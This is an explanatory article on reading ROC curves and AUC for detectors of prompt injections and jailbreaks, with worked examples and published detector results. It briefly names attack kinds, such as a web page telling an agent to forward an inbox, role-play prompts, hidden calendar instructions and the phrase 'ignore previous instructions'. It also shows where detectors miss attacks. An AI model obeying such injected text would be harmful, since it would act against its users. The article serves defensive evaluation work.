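# Reading ROC curves and AUC values for prompt-injection and jailbreak detectors

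## How is a ROC curve drawn for a detector of prompt injections or jailbreaks?

A detector of prompt injections or jailbreaks is a model that reads text entering or leaving a language model and scores how likely it is to contain an attack. It flags every text whose score reaches a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold can catch more attacks, but it can also flag more harmless texts. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this tradeoff by plotting the share of attacks flagged against the share of harmless texts flagged at each possible threshold. The name comes from radar engineers, who developed the curve during the Second World War. Evaluations often reduce the curve to one number, the area under it (AUC, or AUROC).

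### The attacks, and where a detector sits

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits how untrusted input is combined with a prompt from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the text. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants the text in something the model will read later, such as a web page or an email. NIST also defines a jailbreak as a direct attack meant to get around restrictions on a model's outputs, such as its refusal of harmful requests.

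Sources define "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" differently. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection and notes that people often use the terms interchangeably. The model card of Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, a small open detector, distinguishes them by target: an injection uses untrusted data to make a model follow unintended instructions, while a jailbreak overrides the safety features built into the model.

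The wording matters because it determines which test texts count as attacks. Prompt Guard 2 labels a text malicious if the text explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to work. Meta dropped the previous version's separate "injection" label because it found that objective too broad to be useful. A test set built on a wider definition will contain attacks that Meta never meant this detector to flag, and each will count as a miss.

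In a chatbot, the detector usually sits in front of the model. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, describes an input guard that screens the user's prompt and an output guard that screens the reply. Agents, which call tools such as email search or bank transfers, also need screening around those calls. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) studied detectors that read every tool output before the agent does. If the detector flags an output, the system drops it or stops the task and asks a human. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* checks whether a tool call fits the user's request before the call runs, and whether the returned data fits the request afterwards.

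The detector's position also determines what counts as one "text", and all the rates below are shares of texts. ProtectAI v2, a detector from 2024, flagged 30.1% of the harmless tool outputs that Liu took from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks. But a task involves several tool outputs, and 69.1% of the tasks had at least one flagged output. A reader who confuses the two rates will badly misjudge how often the agent gets stuck.

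### Where the score comes from

Many detectors are small encoders, language models that classify text instead of writing it. Prompt Guard 2 86M is a version of Microsoft's mDeBERTa that Meta fine-tuned on benign and malicious texts. For each text it produces two raw numbers (logits), *b* for "benign" and *m* for "malicious", and the softmax function turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

score = e^m / (e^m + e^b)

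With *m* = 2 and *b* = −1, the score is 0.95. The sample code on Meta's card skips this step and prints the label with the larger logit, which is equivalent to using a threshold of 0.5. Labels are enough to run the detector, but they give only one point on the ROC curve. The model reads at most 512 tokens (word pieces) at a time, so longer texts must be split into segments. Liu used the highest segment score as the score for the whole text.

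A general-purpose chat model can do the same job without fine-tuning. Liu gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a prompt containing the user's request and one tool output. The prompt asked whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for, and it allowed only "Yes" or "No" as an answer. The score is P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)), where P(Yes) and P(No) are the model's probabilities for the first word of the answer, each summed over variants in capitals and spacing. If the model puts 60% on "Yes", 20% on "No" and the rest on other words, the score is 0.75.

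Other detectors prompt a model to write a confidence score as part of its answer. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* prompts for a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1, and the guardrail fires when the confidence reaches a threshold set by the developer, 0.7 in the documentation's example. The model may write only a few distinct values, which would give the ROC curve few measured points.

A developer with access to a model's internals can train a probe. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) fitted a logistic regression to a chat model's hidden representations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model reads. They used 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts and chose the layer by cross-validation. Such a probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. The same study included a baseline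 that scores a text by its perplexity, roughly how improbable its wording is according to a language model. Perplexity can exceed 1, but it works just as well for drawing a ROC curve.

These scores are often not the probability that a text is an attack. In Liu's tests, PIGuard, an encoder from 2025, gave a score of 1.00 to a banking tool's message "Password updated." A 0.9 from one detector also may not mean the same as a 0.9 from another. The ROC curve avoids these problems because it uses only the order in which a detector ranks the texts.

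### Four outcomes and four rates

At a given threshold, every text in a labeled test set falls into one of four boxes.

| | Detector flags the text | Detector passes the text |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN), a miss |
| Benign text | False positive (FP), a false alarm | True negative (TN) |

Four rates follow from the counts:

- True-positive rate (TPR), or recall: TP / (TP + FN), the share of attacks that the detector flags.
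- False-positive rate (FPR): FP / (FP + TN), the share of benign texts that the detector flags.
- Precision: TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged texts that are attacks.
- Prevalence, or base rate: (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN), the share of all screened texts that are attacks.

People mix up the false-positive rate and precision because both involve false alarms. The false-positive rate is the share of benign texts that the detector flags, while precision is the share of flagged texts that are attacks. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% can still produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough.

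The ROC curve plots only TPR and FPR. TPR is calculated from the attacks and FPR from the benign texts, so adding a second copy of every benign text does not change the curve. The duplication would lower precision at any threshold that produces at least one false alarm and one true positive.

A true positive also does not necessarily mean that the detector prevented harm, since the flagged jailbreak might have failed against the model anyway. Tehabsim and colleagues interpret their true-positive rates only as measures of how often attack prompts are detected, after a manual audit found that the labels in two standard jailbreak benchmarks did not reliably indicate actionable harm.

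### A curve from ten texts

Suppose a detector has scored four attacks and six benign texts. The threshold starts above the highest score, so the detector flags nothing, and then drops to flag one more text at each step.

| Threshold | Text that the detector now also flags | TP | FP | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.97 | none | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.97 | Attack: web page ordering the agent to forward the user's inbox | 1 | 0 | 0% | 25% |
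| 0.93 | Benign: "Why does 'ignore previous instructions' work on chatbots?" | 1 | 1 | 17% | 25% |
| 0.90 | Attack: role-play prompt telling the model to drop its rules | 2 | 1 | 17% | 50% |
| 0.62 | Attack: instruction hidden in a calendar invitation | 3 | 1 | 17% | 75% |
| 0.55 | Benign: request for a film villain's monologue | 3 | 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 0.40 | Benign: README file with installation commands | 3 | 3 | 50% | 75% |
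| 0.35 | Attack: harmful request broken into innocent-looking parts | 4 | 3 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.20 | Benign: customer complaint | 4 | 4 | 67% | 100% |
| 0.10 | Benign: recipe | 4 | 5 | 83% | 100% |
| 0.05 | Benign: question about the weather | 4 | 6 | 100% | 100% |

The ROC curve has FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis, with the points joined in order. Each of the four attacks moves the line up by a quarter, and each of the six benign texts moves it right by a sixth. From the bottom left corner, the line goes up one step, right one, up two, right two, up one and right three, which brings it to the top right corner. If an attack and a benign text had shared a score, they would have crossed the threshold together, and that part of the line would have sloped.

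Papers differ on whether a text counts as flagged when its score equals the threshold. In this report it does, but Tehabsim and colleagues flag only scores above the threshold. This choice changes the threshold for each point on the curve but not the curve itself.

Each point on the curve is an operating point, a pair of rates that the detector can achieve. At threshold 0.62, it catches 75% of attacks and flags 17% of benign texts. Precision at that point is also 75%, since three of the four flagged texts are attacks. But attacks make up 40% of this small test set, far more than one would expect in ordinary traffic, so the precision figure doesn't apply outside it.

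The harmless question that scores 0.93 worsens the curve most. It quotes an injection, and it outscores three of the four attacks. While the threshold is above its score, the detector catches only the top attack, and recall is 25%. To catch a second attack, the operator has to lower the threshold past the question and accept a false alarm on one benign text in six. After that, the next two attacks add no false alarms.

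How much this matters depends on how common such texts are. If the test set held 600 benign texts and only this one scored above 0.90, the same step to the right would be 0.17%, which few people would mind. On a forum for security researchers, where people often quote injections, the false positive rate could well be higher than one in six.

*InjecGuard* (2024) tested ProtectAI v2 and Meta's first Prompt Guard on a harmless sentence containing the word "ignore", and both flagged it. The paper calls this tendency to flag harmless text "over-defense" and introduces NotInject, a test set of benign prompts that contain trigger words typical of injections.

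Newer detectors vary a good deal on it. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the false-positive rate of a guard model called Granite rose from 1.77% on prompts with one trigger word to 10.62% on prompts with three, while two others, ShieldGemma and the paper's own LLaDA-Guard, flagged none. A detector that never flags anything would also have a false-positive rate of zero, so an operating point must include the true-positive rate at the same threshold.

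*PIDS-Bench* (2026) examined both halves and chose the threshold using the hard benign texts, an advantage that no deployed detector has. Even so, no threshold gave a fine-tuned DeBERTa detector both a false-positive rate of 5% on those texts and a usable recall. A second detector, based on DistilBERT, reached 5%, but its recall was 78.9%.

### Corners, the diagonal and the missing thresholds

The bottom left corner represents a detector that flags nothing, and the top right corner represents one that flags everything. Every ROC curve runs from one to the other, so even a useless detector reaches 100% TPR at some point on its curve. Liu left two detectors out of the comparison because they flagged every benign README excerpt he gave them, which puts their operating points for such text on the right-hand edge. The top left corner represents perfect detection, with every attack flagged and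 no false alarms. A curve passes through it only if every attack scores higher than every benign text.

The diagonal from bottom left to top right shows the results of random guessing. A program that flags 30% of texts at random will, on average, catch 30% of attacks and flag 30% of benign texts, and other percentages give the other points on the line. Useful detectors lie above the diagonal, but some results fall below it. On BIPIA, a benchmark that hides injections in emails, tables and answers about code, Liu found that ProtectAI v2 at a threshold of 0.5 flagged 12.6% of the benign texts and only 9.0% of the injected ones. On those texts at that threshold, it did worse than flagging the same number of texts at random.

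The finished graph doesn't show the thresholds. Both axes are rates, so a reader can't tell from the curve that the point at 17% and 75% belongs to a threshold of 0.62. Squaring all ten scores would produce the same curve, but the threshold for that point would be 0.38. Anyone who wants to run a detector at a particular point on a published curve therefore needs the threshold from a table or a label on the curve.

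The default setting is a poor substitute. These are the operating points that Liu measured at a threshold of 0.5 on one set of AgentDojo tool outputs:

| Detector | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 20.0% | 58.6% |
| PIGuard | 20.0% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted for "Yes" or "No" | 6.7% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted for "Yes" or "No" | 11.8% | 87.0% |

The Qwen model's point lies above and to the left of PIGuard's, so at these settings Qwen catches more attacks and raises fewer false alarms. Llama catches more attacks than Qwen but also raises more false alarms, so ranking those two would require comparing them at the same false-positive rate. A detector's ROC curve also depends on the test set, because the same threshold can give a different point on different texts. On BIPIA, PIGuard flagged 0.2% of benign texts and caught 92.6% of the injected ones at the same threshold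 of 0.5.

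## What does the area under the curve measure?

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the average true-positive rate over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%. It is also the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign text. The ten texts from the previous section show why these two quantities are always equal.

### Rectangles and pairs

Each benign text moves the curve right by a sixth, so the area under the curve is made up of six rectangles of that width, one for each benign text. The height of each rectangle is the true-positive rate when the threshold reaches its benign text.

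| Benign text | Score | Height of its rectangle (TPR) | Attacks that outscore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question quoting an injection | 0.93 | 25% | 1 of 4 |
| Film villain's monologue | 0.55 | 75% | 3 of 4 |
| README file | 0.40 | 75% | 3 of 4 |
| Customer complaint | 0.20 | 100% | 4 of 4 |
| Recipe | 0.10 | 100% | 4 of 4 |
| Question about the weather | 0.05 | 100% | 4 of 4 |

The heights add up to 4.75, so the area is 4.75 × 1/6 = 0.792. The last column counts pairs of one attack and one benign text. The attack scores higher in 19 of the 4 × 6 = 24 pairs, and 19/24 is also 0.792. The two columns have to match because the true-positive rate at each benign text is the share of attacks that score above it.

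For *A* attacks with scores a₁, a₂, … and *B* benign texts with scores b₁, b₂, …, the formula is:

AUC = (sum of S(aᵢ, bⱼ) over all pairs) / (A × B)

S is 1 if the attack scores higher, ½ if the scores are equal, and 0 if the benign text scores higher. Counting ties as ½ makes the pair count match the area. Suppose the attack at 0.35 had scored 0.40, the same as the README file. That pair would count as ½ instead of 0, for a total of 19.5/24, or 0.813. On the graph, the two texts would cross the threshold together, and the line would slope from 75% up to 100% over the README file's sixth of the axis. The average height there would be 87.5%, which also gives an area of 0.813.

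The sum in this formula is the Mann–Whitney *U* statistic, also known in a slightly different form as the Wilcoxon statistic. Statisticians use it to test whether values in one group tend to be higher than values in another. AUC is *U* divided by the number of pairs. *U* can also be calculated from ranks, without comparing every pair. When the ten texts are ranked from lowest score to highest, the attacks hold ranks 4, 7, 8 and 10, which add up to 29. If the attacks had the four lowest scores, their ranks would add up to 10. The difference, 19, is the number of pairs in which the attack scores higher.

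Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, explained this equivalence to radiologists with a real example. One reader rated 109 CT images, 51 abnormal and 58 normal, on a five-point scale of suspicion. Of the 2,958 pairs of one abnormal and one normal image, the abnormal image had the higher rating in 2,487, the two tied in 310, and the normal image had the higher rating in 161. Counting each tie as half, the abnormal image had the higher rating in a proportion of 0.893 of the pairs, which is exactly the area under the curve when straight lines join its points. The equivalence requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed, so it also holds for a detector that scores nearly every text close to 0 or 1.

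### Why an AUC of 0.95 doesn't mean 95% correct

An AUC of 0.95 means that a random attack outscores a random benign text 95% of the time, with ties counting half. Hanley and McNeil relate this to an experiment in which an observer sees two items, one with a signal and one without, and has to pick the one with the signal. A detector in front of a chatbot has a harder job because it sees one text at a time, which may or may not be an attack, and has to pass or flag it by comparing the text's score with a threshold.

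A detector's accuracy, the share of texts it classifies correctly, therefore depends on the threshold. In the ten-text example, accuracy is 80% at a threshold of 0.62, 70% at 0.97 and 40% at 0.05, while the AUC is 0.792 whatever the threshold. Accuracy also depends on how common attacks are. If 1% of texts are attacks, a program that gives every text a score of zero and flags nothing is 99% accurate. Its AUC is 0.5, the same as random guessing, because every attack ties with every benign text.

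There is an exact link between the two numbers, but it requires an odd way of setting the threshold. Suppose someone picks a text at random from the test set and uses its score as the threshold. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure…?*, give the average accuracy under this procedure, where π is the share of attacks in the test set:

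average accuracy = π²/2 + (1 − π)²/2 + 2π(1 − π) × AUC

If a detector's threshold is set at the score of a randomly chosen text, and there are equal numbers of attacks and benign texts, its average accuracy is 1/4 + AUC/2. An AUC of 0.95 then corresponds to an average accuracy of 72.5%, and even a perfect AUC of 1 gives only 75%, because a threshold chosen at random often misclassifies many texts.

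### Changes that leave AUC alone

AUC depends only on which text in each pair has the higher score. Applying any strictly increasing function to the scores preserves that order and therefore the AUC. For example, Prompt Guard 2's softmax score rises with the gap between its two logits, *m* − *b*, so an evaluator could use the gap itself as the score and get the same AUC.

AUC is convenient for comparing detectors whose scores are on different scales. But a reader can't tell from AUC or the ROC curve where a sensible threshold lies, or whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of an attack. To check the latter, an evaluator has to collect texts with scores near 0.9 and count how many are attacks.

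Like the curve, AUC stays the same when prevalence changes. With 100 copies of each benign text in the test set, the attack would score higher in 1,900 of 2,400 pairs instead of 19 of 24, while precision at the threshold of 0.62 would fall from 75% to about 3%. AUC can change, however, if the new benign texts are harder to classify, such as forum posts about injections instead of recipes.

Researchers can therefore test on equal numbers of attacks and benign texts and still get an AUC that applies where attacks are rarer or more common, as long as the texts are of the same kinds. But AUC doesn't measure what share of alerts would be real attacks. It also doesn't account for how serious each kind of error is to the operator, who may mind a leaked inbox far more than a blocked README file. Halligan, Altman and Mallett (2015) raised both problems in radiology, where the errors are missed disease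 and false diagnoses, and proposed a measure based on net benefit instead.

### Hand's objection

The statistician David Hand argued in *Measuring classifier performance* (2009) that AUC implies a weighting of misses against false alarms, and that this weighting differs from one classifier to the next. He compared this to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then using the numbers without their units to decide who is taller.

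His argument starts with the cost of errors. Correct decisions cost nothing, and *c* is the cost of a miss divided by the combined cost of a miss and a false alarm. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, *c* is 0.9. Apart from a scaling factor, the average loss per text at a threshold *t* is:

loss = c × π × (1 − TPR(t)) + (1 − c) × (1 − π) × FPR(t)

Each value of *c* has a threshold that minimizes this loss. In the ten-text example, a threshold of 0.97 gives three misses, 0.62 gives one miss and one false alarm, and 0.35 gives three false alarms. So 0.97 minimizes the loss if a false alarm counts more than twice as much as a miss, 0.35 is best if a miss counts more than twice as much as a false alarm, and 0.62 is best in between.

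An operator who doesn't know *c* can take the lowest loss at each plausible value and average these losses. The result depends on how much weight each value gets. Hand showed that if the weights follow the detector's own scores, so that a threshold counts for more when more texts score near it, the average becomes:

average loss = 2π(1 − π) × (1 − AUC)

(This is exact for a smooth curve without dents. For other curves, Hand fills in the dents with straight lines and uses the area under the result.)

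Suppose a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm. Flagging texts at a given score is then worthwhile until nine in ten of them are benign, so the best threshold is the score where the benign share is 0.9. In general, the best threshold for *c* is the score where the benign share equals *c*. If a detector gives many texts scores at which attacks and benign texts are evenly mixed, its AUC therefore puts a lot of weight on the case where misses and false alarms are equally harmful. The AUC of a detector that gives few texts such scores will reflect other ratios of harm. But how harmful a leaked inbox is compared with a blocked README file doesn't depend on which detector the operator installed.

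The differences in weighting can be large. In an example from Hand, two ROC curves both have an AUC of 0.75, but the implied weight on equal costs is about 0.7 for one and zero for the other.

His replacement, the H-measure, uses the same weights for every classifier. By default they follow a Beta(2,2) distribution, a symmetric hump that is highest at equal costs and falls to zero at both extremes. The measure is:

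H = 1 − (average lowest loss) / (the same average for a detector that can't separate the classes)

H is 0 for a useless detector and 1 for a perfect one. In the ten-text example, it is 0.45. Unlike AUC, H changes with prevalence, which Hand considered necessary for any measure of loss.

AUC and H can rank classifiers differently. On a small set of bank customers, Hand fitted one model to personal details such as age and number of children, and another to financial ones such as home value and loan payments. The financial model had the higher AUC, 0.591 against 0.567, but the lower H, 0.035 against 0.038. Both models barely beat guessing and Hand gave no margins of error, so this is evidence that the rankings can differ, but not that they often differ by much.

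Some researchers have since reported the H-measure alongside AUC. *Look Who's Talking* (2021), a study of credit default among small Italian firms, did so because of Hand's criticism. Others object to the H-measure's fixed weights, which *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) calls arbitrary. Hand had himself admitted that the default weighting, Beta(2,2), was partly arbitrary. He advised researchers who know something about their misclassification costs to use other weights and also report the result under the default. He and Anagnostopoulos later revised the default in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012).

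The original default looks like a poor fit for many prompt-injection detectors. It puts only 2.8% of the weight on cases where a miss costs more than nine times as much as a false alarm. An operator whose agent can make bank transfers may well think a miss costs far more than that.

### The reply, and what each side assumes

In *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) accepted Hand's algebra but rejected his assumption that people always use the best threshold. Many users never look at a ROC curve, and the best threshold on one dataset may not be the best on another.

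They set the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen text, the same odd procedure as in the accuracy formula above. Separately, they draw *c* at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. When half the texts are attacks, the expected loss, on a scale where it can be compared with an error rate, is:

expected loss = (1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4

The distribution of costs is now the same for every detector, so Hand's objection no longer applies. The 1/4 is the loss from choosing thresholds blindly, which even a perfect ranking incurs. Flach and colleagues also found that the H-measure is close to an older measure, the area under the cost curve, which plots the lowest achievable loss against a weight that combines costs and prevalence. They saw no stronger case for the H-measure than for the older one.

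Hand and Anagnostopoulos replied in 2013 that the problem remains even without any mention of costs. Suppose every detector's scores have been converted into true probabilities of an attack. If someone expects to flag texts above 90%, that expectation shouldn't depend on which detector they use. Drawing thresholds from the detector's own scores makes it depend on the detector, because one detector may often give probabilities near 90% and another hardly ever.

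They allowed an exception for teams that can review only a fixed share of all texts. The threshold then has to move with the scores, and AUC treats all detectors alike. But AUC also treats every share as equally likely, from almost none of the texts to almost all of them, and they doubted that this would suit real screening.

Neither account of thresholds describes how people usually run injection or jailbreak detectors. A developer who leaves the threshold at 0.5, or copies 0.7 from the documentation, hasn't minimized any loss, so Hand's assumption fails. Developers don't set the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen text either.

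AUC is also the average true-positive rate across all false-positive rates, a reading closer to the approach of a team that first decides what share of benign texts it is willing to flag, say 1%. The average gives every false-positive rate the same weight for every detector, so it is at least consistent. Hand would reply that the false-positive rate is a choice, while misclassification costs are part of the problem, and that one generally can't hold the distributions of both fixed across classifiers. This seems less convincing for a chatbot whose users will tolerate only so many interruptions, since the limit on false alarms is then part of the problem too. The main difficulty for a team with a 1% limit is that 99% of the weight in the average falls on false-positive rates above it.

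The dispute does not affect the pair-counting interpretation of AUC. Flach and colleagues point out that Hand criticizes AUC as a measure of classification performance, and that the chance of ranking a random pair correctly involves no weights that vary with the model.

### Comparing rankings before choosing a threshold

AUC is useful when a developer wants to compare how well detectors rank one fixed test set and hasn't chosen a threshold yet. For example, someone training a probe may want to know which layer of the chat model best separates attacks from benign prompts. The probes may score on different scales, and AUC lets the developer compare them without tuning a threshold for each. Every probe should be tested on the same texts, because otherwise a higher AUC may only mean that its pairs were easier to rank.

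A small difference in AUC may be due to chance. Hanley and McNeil's AUC of 0.893 had a standard error of 0.032, even though it was based on almost 3,000 pairs, because the pairs came from only 109 images. When detectors are tested on the same texts, chance affects their AUCs in similar ways, so the standard error of the difference between them is often smaller. Even so, a lead of 0.01 on a test set of that size is weak evidence that one detector is better.

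A detector whose curve lies above another's everywhere catches more attacks at every false-positive rate and has the higher AUC. But a higher AUC doesn't guarantee that a detector catches more attacks at every false-positive rate, because the curves may cross. Hand thought crossings were likely in practice, especially between similar classifiers, and cited a 1998 comparison in which a single classifier was best across the whole curve on only one of ten datasets.

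## Why can a detector with an AUC near 1 miss most attacks at a usable threshold?

False-positive rates below 1% take up a hundredth of the horizontal axis of a ROC curve, so the curve's height there can change the AUC by at most 0.01. A detector that catches no attacks until it has flagged 1% of benign texts can still have an AUC of 0.99. An operator who needs a false-positive rate below 1% would catch no attacks with it.

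### What one operating point allows

If an evaluation gives a single operating point, with false-positive rate *f* and true-positive rate *t*, that point limits the AUC because a ROC curve never falls from left to right. It doesn't determine the AUC exactly.

The smallest area belongs to a curve that stays at zero until *f*, jumps to *t*, and stays there until the right-hand edge. The area under it is a rectangle of height *t* and width 1 − *f*. The largest area belongs to a curve that rises to *t* at once, stays there until *f*, and then jumps to 100%. It loses only a rectangle of width *f* and height 1 − *t* in the top left corner. Therefore:

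t(1 − f) ≤ AUC ≤ 1 − f(1 − t)

In the ten-text example, the detector catches 75% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 17%. That point is consistent with any AUC from 0.625 to 0.958, and the actual AUC is 0.792. By the same formula, a detector that catches no attacks at a false-positive rate of 1% could have any AUC from 0 to 0.99.

Readers more often know the AUC and want the true-positive rate. Rearranging the upper limit gives the lowest rate that is possible:

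t ≥ 1 − (1 − AUC)/f

If 1 − AUC is at least *f*, the right-hand side is zero or negative, and the AUC guarantees nothing at that false-positive rate.

| AUC | Lowest possible TPR at 5% FPR | At 1% FPR | At 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.995 | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.998 | 96% | 80% | 0% |
| 0.9995 | 99% | 95% | 50% |

Rounding matters here. An AUC printed as 0.99 could be 0.985, which guarantees only 70% at a false-positive rate of 5%.

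### Prompt Guard 1 and 2

Meta published both AUC and recall for its Prompt Guard detectors. It tested them on English jailbreaks from a private benchmark, built from datasets it had not used in training. The table compares Meta's recall figures with the lowest recall possible at each AUC, and with the recall expected if the scores followed normal distributions.

| Detector | AUC | Lowest possible recall at 1% FPR | Recall expected from normal scores | Recall Meta measured |
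|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 0% | 79% | 21.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 0.995 | 50% | 91% | 88.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.998 | 80% | 96% | 97.5% |

The larger of the new versions had an AUC only 0.011 higher than the first version's, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it missed 2.5% of attacks, compared with 78.8% for the first version. Someone who saw only the AUCs would probably have considered the two detectors about equally good.

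The expected values come from a simple model. Benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and attack scores follow the same distribution moved up by *d*. The gap between a random attack and a random benign text then has mean *d* and standard deviation √2, so the AUC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. The threshold that flags a share *f* of benign texts is −Φ⁻¹(f). Putting these together:

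TPR = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC) + Φ⁻¹(FPR))

For Prompt Guard 1, *d* is 3.15 and the threshold for a 1% false positive rate is 2.33. The average attack scores 0.82 standard deviations above the threshold, so 79% of attacks score above it. Real detector scores are not normal, but the calculation still holds if some increasing function of them is normal in both groups with equal spread, because only the order of the scores matters.

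Both new detectors come close to this prediction, but Prompt Guard 1 falls far short of it, probably because a small group of benign texts have very high scores. At the 1% threshold, 78.8% of attacks score too low to be caught, so each benign text above the threshold outscores at least that share of attacks. Under the normal model, that share would be 21%.

The highest-scoring 1% of benign texts account for most of the detector's ranking errors. An AUC of 0.987 means that 130 of every 10,000 pairs of one attack and one benign text are in the wrong order, and at least 79 of those 130 involve this top 1%. On average, more than 99% of attacks score higher than a random benign text from the other 99%. Prompt Guard 1 ranked nearly all benign texts very well, but the few exceptions made it miss most attacks at a strict threshold.

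Meta hasn't published the individual scores, but a test on other data also found benign texts with very high scores. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) tested Prompt Guard 1 on a benchmark of chatbot conversations and application prompts, some with injections. The detector flagged 2.9% of benign texts at a threshold of 0.5 and 1.8% at 0.999. At 0.99988, it still flagged 1.03% and caught 12.8% of the injections. About one benign text in a hundred therefore scored at least 0.99988.

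Meta attributes the improvement in Prompt Guard 2 to a new loss function, the quantity that training minimizes. Besides the usual penalty for wrong labels, it adds a penalty when a benign prompt has a large negative "energy", a number calculated from both logits that is strongly negative when either logit is large. Meta says this discourages the model from overfitting to the benign training texts, and that prompts resembling known injections now reliably get the highest scores, even on unfamiliar data. This would explain why recall at a 1% false-positive rate improved so much more than the AUC. But Meta also expanded the training data and changed the tokenizer, and the model card doesn't separate the effects of these changes.

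Liu later tested both versions at a false-positive rate of 1%. On tool outputs from AgentDojo, Prompt Guard 1 caught 9.5% of injections and the 86M version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4%. On BIPIA, however, Prompt Guard 1 caught more, 36.0% against 10.4%. One possible reason is that Liu counted Prompt Guard 1's "injection" label, which Meta later dropped as too broad, and many BIPIA attacks are just instructions to do an unrelated task.

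### From 11% to 100% of attacks

The contrast between AUC and recall can be even sharper when attacks all get similar scores. Tehabsim and colleagues found this with MTK, a 2026 detector that compares a prompt's hidden representations with those of 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts. MTK uses an outlier-detection algorithm to turn the comparisons at successive layers into a score.

One of their test families was SAA ("simple adaptive attacks"), jailbreaks made from a template and a suffix designed to get past the model's refusals. They chose a threshold meant to flag 5% of benign prompts, based on about 1,000 prompts that real users had sent to a chatbot, and measured the false-positive rate on 500 others.

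With Llama-2 as the chat model, MTK had an AUC of 0.942 on SAA. At the chosen threshold, it flagged 27 benign prompts (5.4%) and caught 57 of the 500 attacks (11.4%). At a slightly lower threshold, it flagged 38 benign prompts (7.6%) and caught all 500 attacks.

The two points nearly determine the AUC. Up to 5.4%, the curve can't be higher than 11.4%, and from 7.6% onwards it is at 100%. In between, it lies somewhere from 11.4% to 100%. The smallest and largest possible areas are:

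0.022 × 0.114 + 0.924 × 1 = 0.927

0.054 × 0.114 + 0.946 × 1 = 0.952

The reported AUC of 0.942 lies inside this range. When almost all attacks have similar scores, the curve is nearly a single vertical step, and the AUC is roughly 1 minus the false-positive rate at that step. Here, 0.942 mostly means that about 6% of benign prompts score higher than the typical SAA attack. An operator who can flag 8% of benign prompts catches all of these attacks, but one who can flag only 5% catches almost none. The normal model would have predicted a true-positive rate of 73% at the chosen threshold.

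All 500 SAA prompts contained the same harmful request, but that probably doesn't explain why their scores were so similar. Tehabsim and colleagues also built 850 attacks with different requests and got nearly the same result, an AUC of 0.940 and a true-positive rate of 11.2%. Removing the suffixes from these attacks raised the AUC to 0.979 and the true-positive rate to 93.5%.

With Llama-3 as the chat model, MTK's AUC on the original SAA prompts was 0.918. The threshold flagged 3.2% of benign prompts and caught one attack in 500, where the normal model would have predicted 55%. (MTK did better on most other attack families, and its results on SAA also depended on the reference prompts.)

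Tehabsim and colleagues call these cases operating-point failures. The detector scores the attacks above most benign prompts, but not above the few highest-scoring ones that determine a strict threshold. In a ranking failure, the attacks don't outscore most benign prompts. On Llama-3, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.586 on SAA, and another detector, HiddenDetect, had an AUC of 0.090. Like MTK, both caught essentially none of these attacks at the 5% setting.

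The false-positive rate needed to catch every attack is at least 1 − AUC, because a ROC curve loses no more area once it reaches 100% detection. For SAA on Llama-3, that means at least 8.2% for MTK, 41.4% for the probe and 91% for HiddenDetect. Lowering the threshold might be an option for MTK if the application can tolerate that many false alarms. It clearly isn't for the other two, which would need different scores. An operator with a 1% limit on false positives can't use any of the three against SAA.

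### When two curves cross

Suppose a graph has two ROC curves. Curve A goes straight up from the bottom left corner to a true-positive rate of 70%. Curve B runs along the bottom edge until the false-positive rate reaches 5%, then jumps to a true-positive rate of 90%. Each curve then climbs in a straight line to the top right corner. B crosses A during its jump and stays above it until they meet in the corner.

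Detector A has an AUC of 0.85, and detector B has an AUC of 0.90. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, A catches 70% of attacks and B catches none. At 10%, A catches 73% and B catches 91%. B has the higher AUC because it catches more attacks over 95% of the false-positive axis, including many rates at which nobody would run either detector.

One classifier can be better than another over only part of the range, which Sameni (2025) calls local dominance in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*.

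In several published comparisons, ROC curves cross, so the curve with the higher AUC has the lower true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. In Liu's test of Sheltron, a small detector for agents, adding the user's request to the input raised the AUC on AgentDojo from 0.86 to 0.91 but lowered the true-positive rate at 1% false positives from 20.1% to 9.0%. Anyone tuning the detector by AUC would have kept the change. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use of the input, so the result may not reflect its normal performance.

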